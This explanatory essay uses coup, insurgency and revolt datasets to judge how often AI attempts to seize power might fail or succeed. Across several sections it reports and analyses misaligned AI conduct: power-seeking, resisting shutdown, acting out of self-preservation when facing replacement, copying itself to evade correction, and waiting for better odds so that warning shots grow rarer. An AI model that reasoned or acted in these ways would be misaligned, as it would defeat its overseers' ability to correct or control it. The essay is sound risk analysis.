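# Failed coups, rebellions and insurgencies as analogies for AI attempts to seize power

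## What is being compared, and what is in dispute?

An AI takeover would be a seizure of power by AI systems that permanently removes nearly all humans from control of their future. None has happened, so people who try to judge how one might go often look to human power struggles such as coups, insurgencies, slave revolts, mutinies and conquests. Some think of the many plots and uprisings that governments crushed, and expect humans to notice and stop an AI system's attempt in much the same way. Others think of struggles that started small and grew faster than anyone could respond, and expect a partial AI success to grow until humans permanently lose control.

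### Why an AI system might seek power

The concern starts with misaligned AI systems, which competently pursue aims their developers and users did not intend. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a 2021 report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith likens such a system to an employee who steals from the company, as opposed to one who gives a bad presentation.

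Developers train a modern AI system by rewarding behaviour that scores well, rather than writing its aims into it line by line, so it may learn aims they did not intend. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026) retells some small cases in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. Researchers who wanted a system to stack a red brick on a blue one rewarded it for the height of the red brick's top, and it learned to stand the red brick on end. Another system, trained to open chests with keys, hoarded keys and ignored the chests once keys were plentiful.

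Carlsmith gives the example of a system that runs an electrical grid and, in certain storms, sends power to only one of the two towns it should serve. This failure doesn't threaten humanity. The danger would be of a different order if the system broke into other computers to plan its deliveries better, or resisted when the operators tried to take it off the grid. Carlsmith expects such behavior from capable planners because power helps with almost any goal. A system that stays switched on and has more money and computers can get more of whatever it is after. This idea is called instrumental convergence. OpenAI saw a crude version of it when training two teams of simulated players at hide and seek. The players were rewarded only for seeing or staying unseen, yet both teams learned to seize the movable blocks and ramps and lock them in place.

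Thorstad objects that power being useful to an agent does not mean the agent will pursue it, let alone pursue it far enough to disempower humanity. Money is useful to nearly everyone, but most people would not rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other people and the law. Thorstad adds that language models understand such competing values well, and reports that one refused outright when asked whether it would give people tumours to speed up cancer research. Carlsmith's report contains a partial answer, which is that a developer who penalises a system for lying may only teach it to avoid the lies that get detected.

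Carlsmith has since partly conceded the main point. In a later essay, *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?*, Carlsmith admits to having left instrumental convergence too vague, and instead considers an AI system's whole set of options: how likely an attempt to seize power is to succeed, what the system would have to do along the way, how bad failure would be, and how good the outcome would be if it behaved well instead. In a talk in September 2025, Carlsmith observed that nobody runs for president to get a cup of coffee in the next five minutes. On this view, some systems might try to seize power but many would not, and the comparison with human plotters is useful mainly for understanding what happens once a system tries.

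### Six premises

Carlsmith's report breaks the worry into six premises about the period up to 2070. They concern systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power (such as hacking or political strategy), that make and carry out plans, and that understand how power over people would affect those plans. Carlsmith gave each premise a probability, assuming the earlier ones hold.

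Others have since estimated probabilities for the same premises. According to Carlsmith's *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, the forecasting company Good Judgment gave the report to 21 superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. They worked first alone and then as a team. Carlsmith (2023) published their final medians in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*.

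| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems. | 65% | 80% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them. | 80% | 90% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy. | 40% | 58% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and together do more than $1 trillion of damage. | 65% | 25% |
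| 5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity. | 40% | 5% |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential. | 95% | 40% |

Carlsmith's six estimates multiply to about 5%, but they are uncertain. Carlsmith raised the total to above 10% in May 2022, and found that low or high estimates for the premises gave totals from about 1% to about 40%. The AI safety researcher Nate Soares called 5% much too low in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. The superforecasters put the probability of the whole chain at 1%. Carlsmith did not lower the estimate much in response, partly because superforecasters have less of a track record on such long-range questions. Multiplying the probabilities of many steps may also bias any total downwards, since people find it hard to imagine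 fully that all the earlier steps have come true.

The table shows where the disagreement lies but doesn't settle it. Multiplying the first four premises gives about 14% for Carlsmith and about 10% for the superforecasters, so they roughly agree, by different routes, on how likely AI systems are to do a trillion dollars' worth of damage in pursuit of power. Including the fifth premise lowers the figures to 5.4% and 0.5%. Most of that tenfold gap comes from the step from great damage to permanent loss of control, which shorter versions of the argument tend not to state separately. *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, published by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, makes a single claim that such systems could disempower humanity, with no separate stage at which they do enormous harm and humans still have a chance to stop them.

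### From a trillion dollars to permanent loss of control

The fourth premise's threshold of a trillion dollars, in 2021 money, is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. Carlsmith also cites about $770 billion for the Chernobyl nuclear disaster and an estimate of $16 trillion for Covid-19 in the United States alone. Societies have absorbed losses well above the threshold, and their governments kept functioning. But unlike contamination from a reactor, the AI systems in the fourth premise would have a plan for defeating the people trying to contain them, and would adjust it as those people responded. This is the best reason to compare them with rebels and plotters instead of accidents.

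Carlsmith uses "correction" to mean noticing such behaviour and stopping it. Correction may be easy, as when laboratory staff see that a system has tried to open a Bitcoin wallet and shut the system down, or very hard, as when a system has copied itself onto an unknown number of computers around the world.

Those who expect correction to work think that humans would stop most attempts early and contain the rest. A contained attempt may still do a great deal of damage, but its opponents stop it before it reaches full control. A system could be a brilliant hacker and still lack factories, money or people to act for it, and it would face defenders with their own AI tools. A frightening failure would also bring product recalls, new laws and perhaps international bans, which would make the next attempt harder. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who reviewed the report, holds roughly this view.

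The opposite expectation is that each success makes the next one easier. A system could use stolen money to buy computing power and run more copies of itself, which could then steal more money or recruit people to work for it. Patient systems might wait until the odds improve, so that the early and harmless failures Carlsmith calls warning shots become rarer as the danger rises. Very fast progress in AI would leave little time to learn from any failure. One failure may also lead to others. If some misaligned systems have already thrown society into disorder, others that had behaved well may find that an attempt is now worth the risk.

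An attempt could also partly succeed. Humans might be unable to dislodge a system, or unwilling to accept the consequences of doing so, but still confine it to a limited domain. Carlsmith doubts that this arrangement would last, because the system would still have reasons to seek more power and further chances to take it.

All this assumes that an attempt could succeed or fail. Much of the older writing on AI risk starts from a single system with what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for complete world domination. If a system could take over easily and by many routes, we would learn little about it from the successes and failures of human conspirators. Carlsmith thinks such a lead is plausible if progress is very fast, but far from certain, because somewhat weaker AI systems would already be in use for both defence and competition. History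 is most useful as a guide if no system has such a lead.

### Kinds of seizure

People use words such as "coup" and "revolt" loosely. The events behind them differ in who acts, from what position and against whom.

| Kind | Who acts | From what position | Against whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coup attempt | The military or other state elites | Inside the state, with some of its weapons or offices already in their hands | The sitting executive |
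| Insurgency | An armed group, in a sustained campaign | Outside the government | The government |
| Revolt | People such as enslaved workers or a ship's crew | Under the direct control of others | Those who control them |
| Mass non-cooperation | Citizens, workers and officials who organise a refusal to obey or work | Inside the economy and administration that any ruler needs | Those who have seized power |
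| Conquest | A force from another society | Outside, with a base of its own | A whole society and its rulers |

A coup attempt must be illegal and overt, so a plot that is only discussed does not count. Non-cooperation is a defence against a seizure of power. It belongs in the comparison because humans might use it against AI systems.

An AI system would partly fit several rows. While it runs on a company's or ministry's computers, it is an insider, like an officer planning a coup. But its operators can also watch it, retrain it and switch it off, which makes it more like a sailor under a captain. Copies that had escaped to other machines would be more like insurgents.

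*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on AI systems that companies use internally, notes that an ordinary coup needs many conspirators, while a few people with very advanced AI might seize power without them. It lists the AI system itself as a possible actor, alongside people with authorised or stolen access to it. Only an attempt by the AI system itself is a takeover by a misaligned system. People who use an obedient system to seize power pose a separate problem, even if many of the same defences apply.

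Humans might lose control to AI systems without any seizure of power, and the history of coups is of little use for understanding such cases. In the 2025 talk, Carlsmith described the central fear as "something akin to a robot rebellion, coup thing", a violent event that anyone would recognise, but also pointed out that humans came to dominate chimpanzees without any joint plan. A listener objected that there was never one event in which humans rose up against the chimpanzees, and Carlsmith agreed. Many AI systems that each gained power separately, while competing and trading, could leave humans similarly powerless.

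### What past cases can and cannot show

The simplest way to use history is to pick a case that looks similar. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) uses Chile, where on 11 September 1973 the armed forces overthrew President Salvador Allende and ended 46 years of democratic rule. The paper acknowledges that humans carried out the whole coup, but suggests that a capable AI system could one day coordinate something similar remotely. The Chilean coup shows that an established order can fall quickly and be hard to restore, but because it succeeded, it cannot show how often that happens.

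A base rate is the share of past cases of a given kind that had a given outcome. Suppose a builder promises a new kitchen in three weeks, and the customer learns that five of the builder's last twenty kitchens were ready on time, a base rate of 25%. But suppose the customer's house is very old, and none of the four kitchens the builder fitted in old houses was ready on time. The twenty kitchens and the four are two different reference classes, sets of past cases that someone has chosen as comparable to the new one. The smaller class is a closer match but has only four cases, and there is no formula for choosing between the two.

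*Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (2026) uses data on 398 coup attempts, of which 173 succeeded and 225 failed, a success rate of 43%. That rate can't be applied directly to the fifth premise, because each successful coup removed the executive of one country, and no coup in history has permanently disempowered nearly all of humanity.

We also can't safely conclude that the chance of a takeover is zero. No human group has had the means to carry one out, and people can freely compile a record of the past only in a world where no takeover has happened. This selection effect distorts the record because the cases we observe are not a random sample of those that could have occurred.

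History is more useful for estimating roughly how often attempts partly succeed (how often plotters take a capital, or rebels survive their first years) and for explaining why attempts succeed or fail. These explanations apply to AI only to the extent that the same causes are present. If coups often fail because one of many conspirators informs on the rest, the risk of betrayal should be much greater for an AI system that depends on human helpers than for one that works through copies of itself.

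Comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons face similar difficulties. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of that literature, cites a warning by Zaidi and Dafoe about arguing from a single case and from a biased record. It also lists differences that limit the comparison, including the speed of AI progress and the fact that AI is software, with no physical material to guard. The single-case problem is milder for coups, which have hundreds of examples, than for conquests by tiny forces, where defeats are more likely than victories to have been forgotten. But collecting more cases does not remove the differences between AI systems and humans. Someone who expects AI systems to be only somewhat better than people at plotting has reason to take the historical frequencies fairly seriously, while someone who expects them to be vastly better can apply little beyond the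 mechanisms, and perhaps not all of those.

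## How often do coup attempts succeed?

About half of the coup attempts that researchers have recorded since 1950 succeeded, counting an attempt as successful if the plotters removed the executive and held power for at least a week. The success rate was about three in four for officers who already belonged to the political elite and less than one in three for other officers. The overall rate excludes plots that ended before anyone acted, and it doesn't measure how long successful plotters stayed in power after the first week.

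### How researchers compiled the list

*Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) lists 457 coup attempts in 94 countries, of which 227 succeeded (49.7%) and 230 failed. Many later studies build on this list.

Powell and Thyne began by merging 14 earlier datasets, which gave 2,141 candidate events. Many entries lacked a month or day, and matching these with dated entries in other datasets left 1,259 events. For 377, at least two sources agreed on the date and outcome. They checked the rest against news archives and other records, and could confirm only 73 as coup attempts by their definition. A search of news reports up to 2010 added seven cases.

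They discarded 171 of the other candidates because they found no evidence that the events had happened, 153 because they were really fighting by insurgents, and 167 because nobody had openly challenged the executive. Most of those 167 were plots and rumours, such as an alleged plot in Haiti in October 2000, when the government arrested eight senior police officers. Nobody can know whether the officers would have gone through with it.

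Powell and Thyne left out plots and rumours partly because large news organisations often miss them, and partly because governments have reasons to invent them, such as to justify declaring an emergency or arresting opponents. Leaving them out makes the list more reliable but also raises the success rate. Counting those 167 events as failures would have lowered it to 36%.

By contrast, Powell and Thyne's decision to include attempts by civilians who held office lowered the measured success rate. Some earlier researchers counted only coups by the armed forces, but a coup can start among politicians and then depend on whether soldiers join. In Senegal in 1962, Prime Minister Mamadou Dia's attempt failed because he could not win enough support in the military. A list restricted to soldiers would omit such failures and make coups look more successful than they are.

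### Plots that never became attempts

The Cline Center at the University of Illinois keeps a larger list that also includes plots. Version 2.2.2 of its *Coup d'État Project*, released in February 2026, covers 1945 to early 2026. It contains 1,161 events, made up of 472 realized coups, 408 attempted coups and 281 conspiracies.

*It Was an Attempted Auto-Coup* (2022) sets out the centre's definitions. A conspiracy is a plan that someone thwarts before the plotters act. If they act and fail, it is an attempted coup. If they seize or remove the target's authority, it is a successful coup, labelled "realized" in the dataset. The definition of a successful coup sets no minimum time in power.

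| Events included | Realized coups | All events | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realized and attempted coups | 472 | 880 | 54% |
| The same, plus known conspiracies | 472 | 1,161 | 41% |

The first rate is the share of attempts that succeed once the plotters have acted, and the second is the share of all known plots that end with the plotters in power. The second, which is lower, is the better comparison for anyone who expects most AI attempts to be stopped before the system acts. For example, if staff at an AI company discover that a system is planning to copy itself to outside computers and shut it down first, the nearest historical parallel is a foiled conspiracy.

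Even 41% is probably too high, because it omits undiscovered and abandoned plots, and we don't know how many there were. If nine plots went unrecorded for every conspiracy on the list, the success rate would be only about 13%. On the other hand, governments may have invented some of the 281 recorded conspiracies.

Researchers tend to find successful coups first, because a change of leader is hard to miss. The Cline Center's revisions give some idea of which events are overlooked. In December 2022 its list had 975 events, of which 441 were realized coups, 346 attempts and 188 conspiracies. By February 2026 it had grown by 31 realized coups, 62 failed attempts and 93 conspiracies. Some of these events took place after 2022, but according to the Cline Center's release notes, 113 of the additions came from combing through other researchers' work. Powell and Thyne had discarded 66 of those, and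 the other 47 came from the Colpus dataset, which Chin, Carter and Wright introduced in *The Varieties of Coups D'état* (2021). The success rate among overt events fell from 56% to 54%, and the rate including conspiracies fell from 45% to 41%.

The centre also counts more kinds of event than Powell and Thyne do. It includes auto-coups, in which a sitting executive illegally takes over the powers of other branches, and attempts by people outside the government. The Illinois News Bureau reported 40 auto-coups in an earlier version of the data. The centre classifies the storming of the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 as both an attempted auto-coup and an attempted coup by dissidents. Powell and Thyne exclude auto-coups because nobody is trying to remove the executive. The centre's 54% and Powell and Thyne's 49.7% therefore describe somewhat different sets of events.

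### A week, ten days or a month

Researchers also disagree about how long plotters must hold power for a coup to count as successful. *Coup d'État Events, 1946-2018* (Marshall and Marshall, 2019) requires at least one month of effective authority. Marshall and Marshall are confident that they have found all the successful coups, less confident about failed attempts, and least confident about plots. *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy* (Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz, 2021) uses ten days, because the period just after a coup is often uncertain and foreign reactions can still affect the result.

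| Dataset | Test of success | Attempts | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powell and Thyne | Seven days | 475 | 235 | 49% |
| Albrecht and colleagues | Ten days | 477 | 229 | 48% |
| Marshall and Marshall | One month | 530 | 210 | 40% |

The last row is weak evidence that many coups collapse between the second week and the fourth. Marshall and Marshall count 25 fewer successes than Powell and Thyne and 55 more attempts, and either difference alone would lower the rate from 49% to about 44%. They also count a coup only if it substantially changes the government's leadership and policies, so the month-long test may not account for all of the missing successes.

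In the study of regime change mentioned earlier, 43% of 398 attempts succeeded, which falls within the same range. A success rate anywhere from 40% to 54% is therefore defensible for overt attempts, depending on the definition.

### Who leads the attempt

Success rates differ much less between datasets than between kinds of plotter. Albrecht and colleagues divided military coups by whether their leaders already held some political power. Those who did are elite officers, who include defence ministers, chiefs of staff and members of a ruling junta. The rest are combat officers, who serve in the army as a job.

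Elite officers succeeded in 76.4% of their coup attempts (about 146 of 191) and combat officers in 29% (about 83 of 286). The usual explanation is that senior officers can coordinate other units more easily and make the outcome look settled.

Elite coups are distinguished from combat-officer coups by political position, which doesn't always match rank. Colonel Gamal Abdel Nasser led the overthrow of Egypt's monarchy in 1952, and this counts as a combat-officer coup even though a general, Muhammad Naguib, took part. Nasser's move against Naguib two years later counts as an elite coup because Nasser was by then a member of the junta. At least 49 of the combat-officer coups had a general among the plotters.

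*Coup leaders* (Eschenauer-Engler and Herre, 2023) identified the leaders of 474 coups between 1950 and 2020. Senior officers were the largest group, and civilians led only a few. But political outsiders led 60% of military attempts. Even a general can be an outsider, because many armies have promoted so many officers that a general may have no political influence.

The same division between elite and combat officers accounts for most of the variation between regions. In Powell and Thyne's original data, the success rate ranged from 46% in the Middle East to 56% in Asia, except in Europe, where it was 33% of only 12 attempts. Asia is also the only region where elite officers led most of the attempts. The last column below shows how many successes each region would have had if its elite and combat officers had succeeded at the worldwide average rate for their group.

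| Region, 1950–2017 | Attempts | Led by combat officers | Successes | Successes expected from who led |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 181 | 119 | 83 | 82 |
| Americas | 142 | 82 | 71 | 70 |
| Middle East and North Africa | 77 | 48 | 36 | 36 |
| Asia | 62 | 28 | 35 | 34 |
| Europe | 15 | 9 | 4 | 7 |

Except in Europe, where there were few attempts, the expected and actual numbers differ by at most one. Knowing who led an attempt is therefore much more informative than knowing its region. The figure of about 50% is an average over plotters with very different access to power, and an AI system that helps run a defence ministry may have little in common with one that answers customers' questions.

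Success rates vary more between individual countries. By 2023, 9 of 13 attempts had succeeded in Haiti and 8 of 12 in Thailand, but only 7 of 20 in Argentina. With so few attempts in each country, chance alone could produce gaps of this size.

### Changes over time

Coup attempts were most frequent in the mid-1960s, with 12 succeeding in 1963 and another 12 in 1966. There were smaller peaks in the mid-1970s and early 1990s, but the long-term trend was downwards. The Hindu, using Powell and Thyne's data, counted only 22 attempts in the 2010s. There were another 14 between January 2020 and July 2023, seven of them in 2021.

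The success rate peaked around 1970 and again around 1980, then declined until the end of the century. From 2003 to 2010, 12 of 18 attempts succeeded (67%). A shift to more senior plotters does not explain this high rate. Combat officers led 36 of the 54 military attempts between 2000 and 2017, a larger share than before, which should have lowered the success rate slightly, judging by earlier coups.

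Eighteen attempts are too few to establish a trend, though. If the true chance of success were still one half, 12 or more of 18 attempts would succeed about 12% of the time.

The recent wave in Africa looks similar. In allAfrica's *Coup Contagion?*, published in December 2025, Salah Ben Hammou and Jonathan Powell counted 11 successful military takeovers on the continent since 2020 and five failures, the latest in Benin that month. That is a success rate of 69%, well above Africa's longer record, which in July 2023 stood at exactly 110 successes and 110 failures since 1950. ISS Africa's *Tackling democratic subversions is the pathway to preventing coups in Africa* gives the same 11 successes:

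| Year | Successful coups in Africa |
|---|---|
| 2020 | Mali |
| 2021 | Chad, Guinea, Mali, Sudan |
| 2022 | Burkina Faso (twice) |
| 2023 | Gabon, Niger |
| 2025 | Guinea-Bissau, Madagascar |

The number of failures is less certain. Index on Censorship reported an earlier list from Powell with five failures in 2021–2023 alone: Niger and Sudan in 2021, Guinea-Bissau and São Tomé and Príncipe in 2022, and Sudan again in 2023. Benin would bring the total to six and the success rate to 65%. Even experts can evidently disagree about borderline cases, and with so few attempts, a single case changes the rate by several percentage points.

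Another attempt failed on 29 August 2026, when soldiers in Niger fought forces loyal to the junta for several hours in the capital. Including it, 11 of 17 or 18 attempts succeeded, or between 61% and 65%. Powell and Thyne added the attempt to their data the same day but waited to code the outcome. They have also announced substantial revisions to the whole list, so all these totals may change.

### What a week in power amounts to

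The seven-day test counts a coup as successful only if the plotters hold power for at least seven days, which excludes those who only disrupted the government. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners deposed President Mikhail Gorbachev for three days, which few people would call a success. In the Dominican Republic in January 1962, General Roberto Echevarría's attempt to overthrow the Council of State collapsed within 48 hours, and his own men arrested him.

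Powell and Thyne call the one-week threshold "somewhat arbitrary". They considered a stricter test from the political scientist Rosemary O'Kane, who asked whether the conspirators had installed a government of their own choosing. They rejected it for two reasons. First, some plotters want to remove a leader without ruling themselves. The leaders of the 2005 coup in Mauritania, for example, held elections and barred members of the military from standing, and their coup still counts as a success. Second, nearly all coup leaders profess democratic aims, which makes their real aims hard to establish.

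Other plotters wanted to stay in power but could not. Major Johnny Paul Koroma overthrew Sierra Leone's elected president in May 1997 and held power for about nine months, long enough to count as a success under any of the tests above. Nigerian troops then captured the capital and restored the president. Haiti's military rulers resigned in October 1994, three weeks after American troops entered the country, and the elected president returned within days.

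Ben Hammou and Powell observe that today's military rulers stay in office much longer than those of the early 2000s, either by putting off elections or by running in them. General Abdourahamane Tchiani, who seized power in Niger in 2023, became transitional president in 2025 and extended military rule until at least 2030. But such rulers can still face coup attempts themselves. Tchiani had given the jihadist insurgency as a reason for his own coup. In allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026), Ben Hammou argues that his failure to defeat it turned soldiers against him and helped to provoke the attempt of August 2026.

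Koroma and the Haitian officers controlled their own states for a time, then lost to foreign armies. AI systems attempting a takeover would have to overcome foreign armies as well.

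## Who chooses to try, and would AI systems try too early?

About half of recorded coup attempts succeeded, but most discontented officers never try, so we can't assume that half of them would succeed if they did. *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts* (Zhu 2024) records 491 attempts since 1950 across more than 12,000 country-years (one country observed for one year), or about four per 100 country-years. Plotters who fail risk prison, exile or death, and sometimes their families suffer too, so people who dislike their odds usually do nothing. The recorded attempts are therefore a selected group, and we need to know how the selection works before applying their success rate to AI systems.

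### The odds that justify an attempt

Suppose a group of officers would gain V from a successful coup and lose C from a failed one, both measured against doing nothing. If their chance of success is p, an attempt is worth pV − (1 − p)C to them on average. This is positive only if

p > C / (V + C).

If the loss is as large as the gain, the officers need a more than 50% chance of success. If the gain is nine times the loss, they need only a little more than 10%, because one success makes up for nine failures. Such officers would go ahead with odds that look hopeless to an outsider, and their decision would be rational given how they value the outcomes.

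Zhu uses the same formula, and treats supreme power and a death sentence as roughly equal in value because both are too hard to value precisely. This puts the threshold at 50%, very close to the 49.9% of attempts that succeeded. The match is suggestive, but the difficulty of measuring the two values is no reason to think they are equal.

The threshold also differs from the average success rate. The threshold is the lowest chance of success that plotters would accept, while the success rate covers all the attempts they make. If a hundred groups had chances spread evenly from 0 to 100%, and all required at least 50%, fifty would go ahead and about 75% of those would succeed. If they required only 10%, ninety would go ahead and about 55% of those would succeed. With this spread, even a threshold close to zero would produce a success rate of about 50%.

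Plotters also misjudge their odds. Those who overestimate them are more likely to act, so even if the errors average out across all discontented officers, the ones who try will tend to be overconfident. Officers who require a 50% chance of success, believe they have 60% and really have 35% will make the attempt and probably fail. Overconfidence pulls the success rate below the threshold officers require, and unusually good opportunities push it above, so a rate near one half could be the result of two large effects that offset each other.

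### What the success rate measures

*When Coups Win* (Capozza 2026) gives a reason why the average chance of success among coup attempts may be close to the minimum that plotters will accept. In its model, a core group of plotters acts as soon as its chance of success justifies the risk of execution. If that chance improves gradually, plotters nearly always act when their odds are barely good enough. The success rate then reflects how plotters weigh risk against reward, not the strength of the regimes they attack.

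This would explain why the success rate has stayed near one half while attempts have become much rarer. A stronger government offers fewer good moments, but plotters still wait for the same odds. Capozza gives the same explanation for the more surprising finding that the actors with the least firepower have the highest success rates. People in comfortable positions lose more by failing, so they should wait for better odds. That could explain some of the gap between elite and combat officers, but so could senior officers' greater ability to coordinate other units.

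The stakes also depend on what the winners will do to the losers. In Capozza's model, winners purge their opponents, so an officer who would rather sit out the fight has a reason to strike first. A reputation for savagery helps plotters until others fear the junta too much to want to join it. Extreme terror makes the state worthless to whoever takes it, so V falls to zero and coup attempts stop. Capozza adds that selective terror protects a regime, while indiscriminate terror topples it. The threshold may explain this, since officers who may be shot even if they stay loyal lose little by rebelling.

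*Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* derives the same threshold for each person deciding whether to join a coup, but reaches a different conclusion about how a regime's weakness affects coups. In its simulations, weaker regimes raise the number of successful coups from 173 to about 200, while the number of attempts stays at 398. In Capozza's model, plotters would notice the weakness and try more often, and the success rate would hardly change. The results differ partly because the simulated plotters are assumed to make an attempt whenever success would benefit them, however strong the regime is, so its strength cannot affect how often they try.

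If Capozza is even roughly right, the success rate of coups depends on the stakes for the plotters, who may hang if they fail and rule if they win, so we can't simply apply that rate to AI systems. A system that acted as soon as it correctly judged its chance of success to be 10% would fail nine times out of ten, while one that waited for 90% would fail once in ten. Whether we should expect many failed attempts or a few successful ones therefore depends heavily on what the systems stand to gain and lose.

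### An AI system's options

Carlsmith's *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024) divides those gains and losses into five factors. The framework covers only systems that make and carry out plans, care about outcomes in the world, and look far enough ahead for a takeover to be useful to them. Carlsmith also assumes that these systems roughly weigh expected gains and losses, though he admits this may not be true.

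| Factor | What it means | Effect on the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Success probability | The system's estimate of its chance of taking over | This is p, which must exceed the threshold. |
| Ambition | How much it values the situation after a successful takeover | More ambition raises V and lowers the threshold. |
| Non-takeover satisfaction | How much it values its best peaceful alternative | More satisfaction lowers V, raises C and raises the threshold. |
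| Failed-takeover aversion | How much it dislikes trying and failing | More aversion raises C and the threshold. |
| Inhibition | How much it dislikes what it would have to do along the way | More inhibition lowers V and raises the threshold. |

In a 2025 essay, Carlsmith applies nearly the same scheme to an employee who could hack into her company's payment system. She has a 50% chance of getting away with about $10 million, but would then have to live abroad under a false name. Her gain from success is what the money would be worth to her as a fugitive, minus her distaste for lying and stealing. If she likes her job and dreads prison, a 50% chance is far too low to make the attempt worthwhile.

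How much an AI system wants to take over likewise depends on the kind of takeover available to it. Someone might gladly accept a peaceful, flourishing kingdom but see no point in ruling one they first had to destroy with nuclear weapons. A system that needs allies with different aims must also expect to share what it gains.

These complications mostly don't apply to a system with the decisive strategic advantage described earlier. If success is almost certain, the system can ignore how bad failure would be. If it has many ways to take over, it can probably find one that avoids whatever it is unwilling to do. A slight preference for having taken over is then enough for it to try. Carlsmith illustrates this with Bostrom's example of a system that is told to make at least one paperclip and takes over the world to check and recheck that it has done so.

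The example no longer works if a takeover can fail. Suppose the system is already 99.9% sure that its paperclip exists, and that humans would destroy the paperclip if a takeover failed. Success could add at most 0.1 percentage points of certainty, so the system should not try unless its chance of success exceeds 99.9%. Few people expect AI systems to care only about a paperclip, but the same calculation applies to any system that can get most of what it wants peacefully.

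### When doing nothing also means losing

A system that expects to be replaced has a much worse peaceful alternative to attempting a takeover. Suppose a successful takeover is worth 100 to the system and a failed one is worth 0. If it values its peaceful future at 50, it needs a 50% chance of success to make an attempt worthwhile. If it values that future at 10, it needs a 10% chance, and at 0, any chance is worth taking.

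Human plotters have faced the same choice. Idi Amin overthrew President Milton Obote of Uganda in 1971, when Obote was trying to remove him from his military command. Zhu treats such acts of self-preservation as exceptions, because the plotters may act even when their odds are poor. But these acts fit the formula well enough if we measure the loss from failure against what would have happened to the plotters if they had not acted.

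Replacement doesn't make every system desperate, though. A system that wants only to finish this week's coding task loses nothing if its developer retires it next month. One with longer-term aims may be content to leave the work to a successor that shares those aims. A failed attempt could set the aims back if it led humans to retrain the successor. The systems with the least to lose by trying are those that have long-term aims, expect no successor to share them, and think waiting will not improve their odds.

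Developers could raise the threshold by making peaceful alternatives more attractive, and Carlsmith thinks there may also be moral reasons to do so. One reader of the 2024 essay doubted that this would work, because they expected misaligned systems to share almost no values with humans, to see almost no value in even the best peaceful option, and to have little reason to trust a promise of later rewards.

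### Why not trade instead?

Another reader, the AI researcher Matthew Barnett, thought Carlsmith's essay missed the main reason to doubt a violent takeover, which is that lawful ways of gaining power may be better. An AI system that wanted paperclips could campaign for the right to own its labour, then sell its services and buy an enormous number of paperclips, which would be less wasteful than war. A takeover would also give everyone whose goals it threatened a reason to resist, including AI systems that care nothing for humans. Barnett expects any future war of conquest to be fought between mixed coalitions of humans and AI systems.

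Barnett argues that if powerful agents with conflicting values tended to attack each other, history would contain far more attempts at violent takeover than it does. Most people disagree with most of humanity about something important, but they still trade and compromise with each other.

One reply was that the downsides Barnett describes would be small for a system powerful enough to take over easily. Barnett answered that even then, a takeover might not be worth it, because its advantage over a compromise may shrink as takeover becomes easier. That could happen if the weaker side, knowing it would lose, offered the stronger side most of what it wanted.

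The historical argument is good evidence that conflicting values alone don't produce violence. But it comes from a world where most people have a tolerable life to lose and very little chance of conquering anyone, and the threshold predicts few attempts under those conditions. It is much weaker evidence about agents with better odds and worse alternatives. AI systems also can't yet take the lawful route Barnett describes, because they would first need the right to own what they earn. Barnett's case would be stronger if they had that right and expected humans to respect it.

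The objection also does not cover every way of losing control. The commenter who asked about easy takeovers imagined AI systems that persuade politicians to legalise heat pollution from their factories, then build so many factories on the sea floor that the oceans boil. Barnett replied that this was close to the violent cases already discussed, but conceded that the argument does not cover a gradual, peaceful handover.

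### Would a reckless system act first?

Even if most AI systems judged their chances accurately, the first attempt might come from one that did not. In *The Leeroy Jenkins principle*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal (2024) named this idea after a video game player who charges at the monsters while his team is still planning and gets everyone killed. A failed attack by a foolish system could alert humans to the danger and ruin the plans of more careful systems.

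titotal imagines 1,000 hostile AI systems that each estimate how many years of preparation they need for, say, an 80% chance of defeating humanity. The right answer is ten years, and their guesses are correct on average, with a standard deviation of two years, so about two-thirds fall between eight and twelve. But the system with the lowest guess attacks first, typically after less than four years. With ten systems, the first attack most often comes after about seven and a half years.

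This happens because each system is as likely to underestimate the preparation needed as to overestimate it. The chance that none attacks early is therefore one in eight with three systems and about one in a thousand with ten. In a second simulation, developers release better systems over five years. The preparation needed falls from ten years to one and the estimates become more accurate, but the median first attack still comes after 1.7 years and is 7.6 years premature.

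According to titotal, caution would prevent early attempts only if every AI system were very cautious. A system that valued victory a million times as much as it feared failure would act on a one-in-a-million chance. Waiting is also dangerous, because humans may discover the plot or a rival may strike first. Once one system has exposed itself, others may attack too, since they can expect a crackdown whatever they do.

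The argument is weaker if the systems make the same mistakes. The simulations assume that every guess is independent, but a thousand copies of one model may all make nearly the same guess. They would then count as one plotter, and the chance of a premature attack would fall to about one half. Carlsmith notes that alignment is highly correlated across copies of a model, and may also be across models trained by similar methods. Their errors of judgement could well be correlated too.

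How fast AI improves also matters. In another simulation, the first systems need a century to prepare, and much better ones arrive over 50 years. A later system then attacks when it is ready and wins, while even the overconfident early systems are still waiting. If the first systems need only 70 years, the first attack is premature again. titotal accepts that the argument would fail if a system went from harmless to unstoppable very quickly, but in January 2024 considered this extremely unlikely.

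However, as Carlsmith noted earlier, more capable systems may wait for better odds. This would make warning shots rarer, because better judgement removes the attempts with a low chance of success, which are the ones that would have served as warnings.

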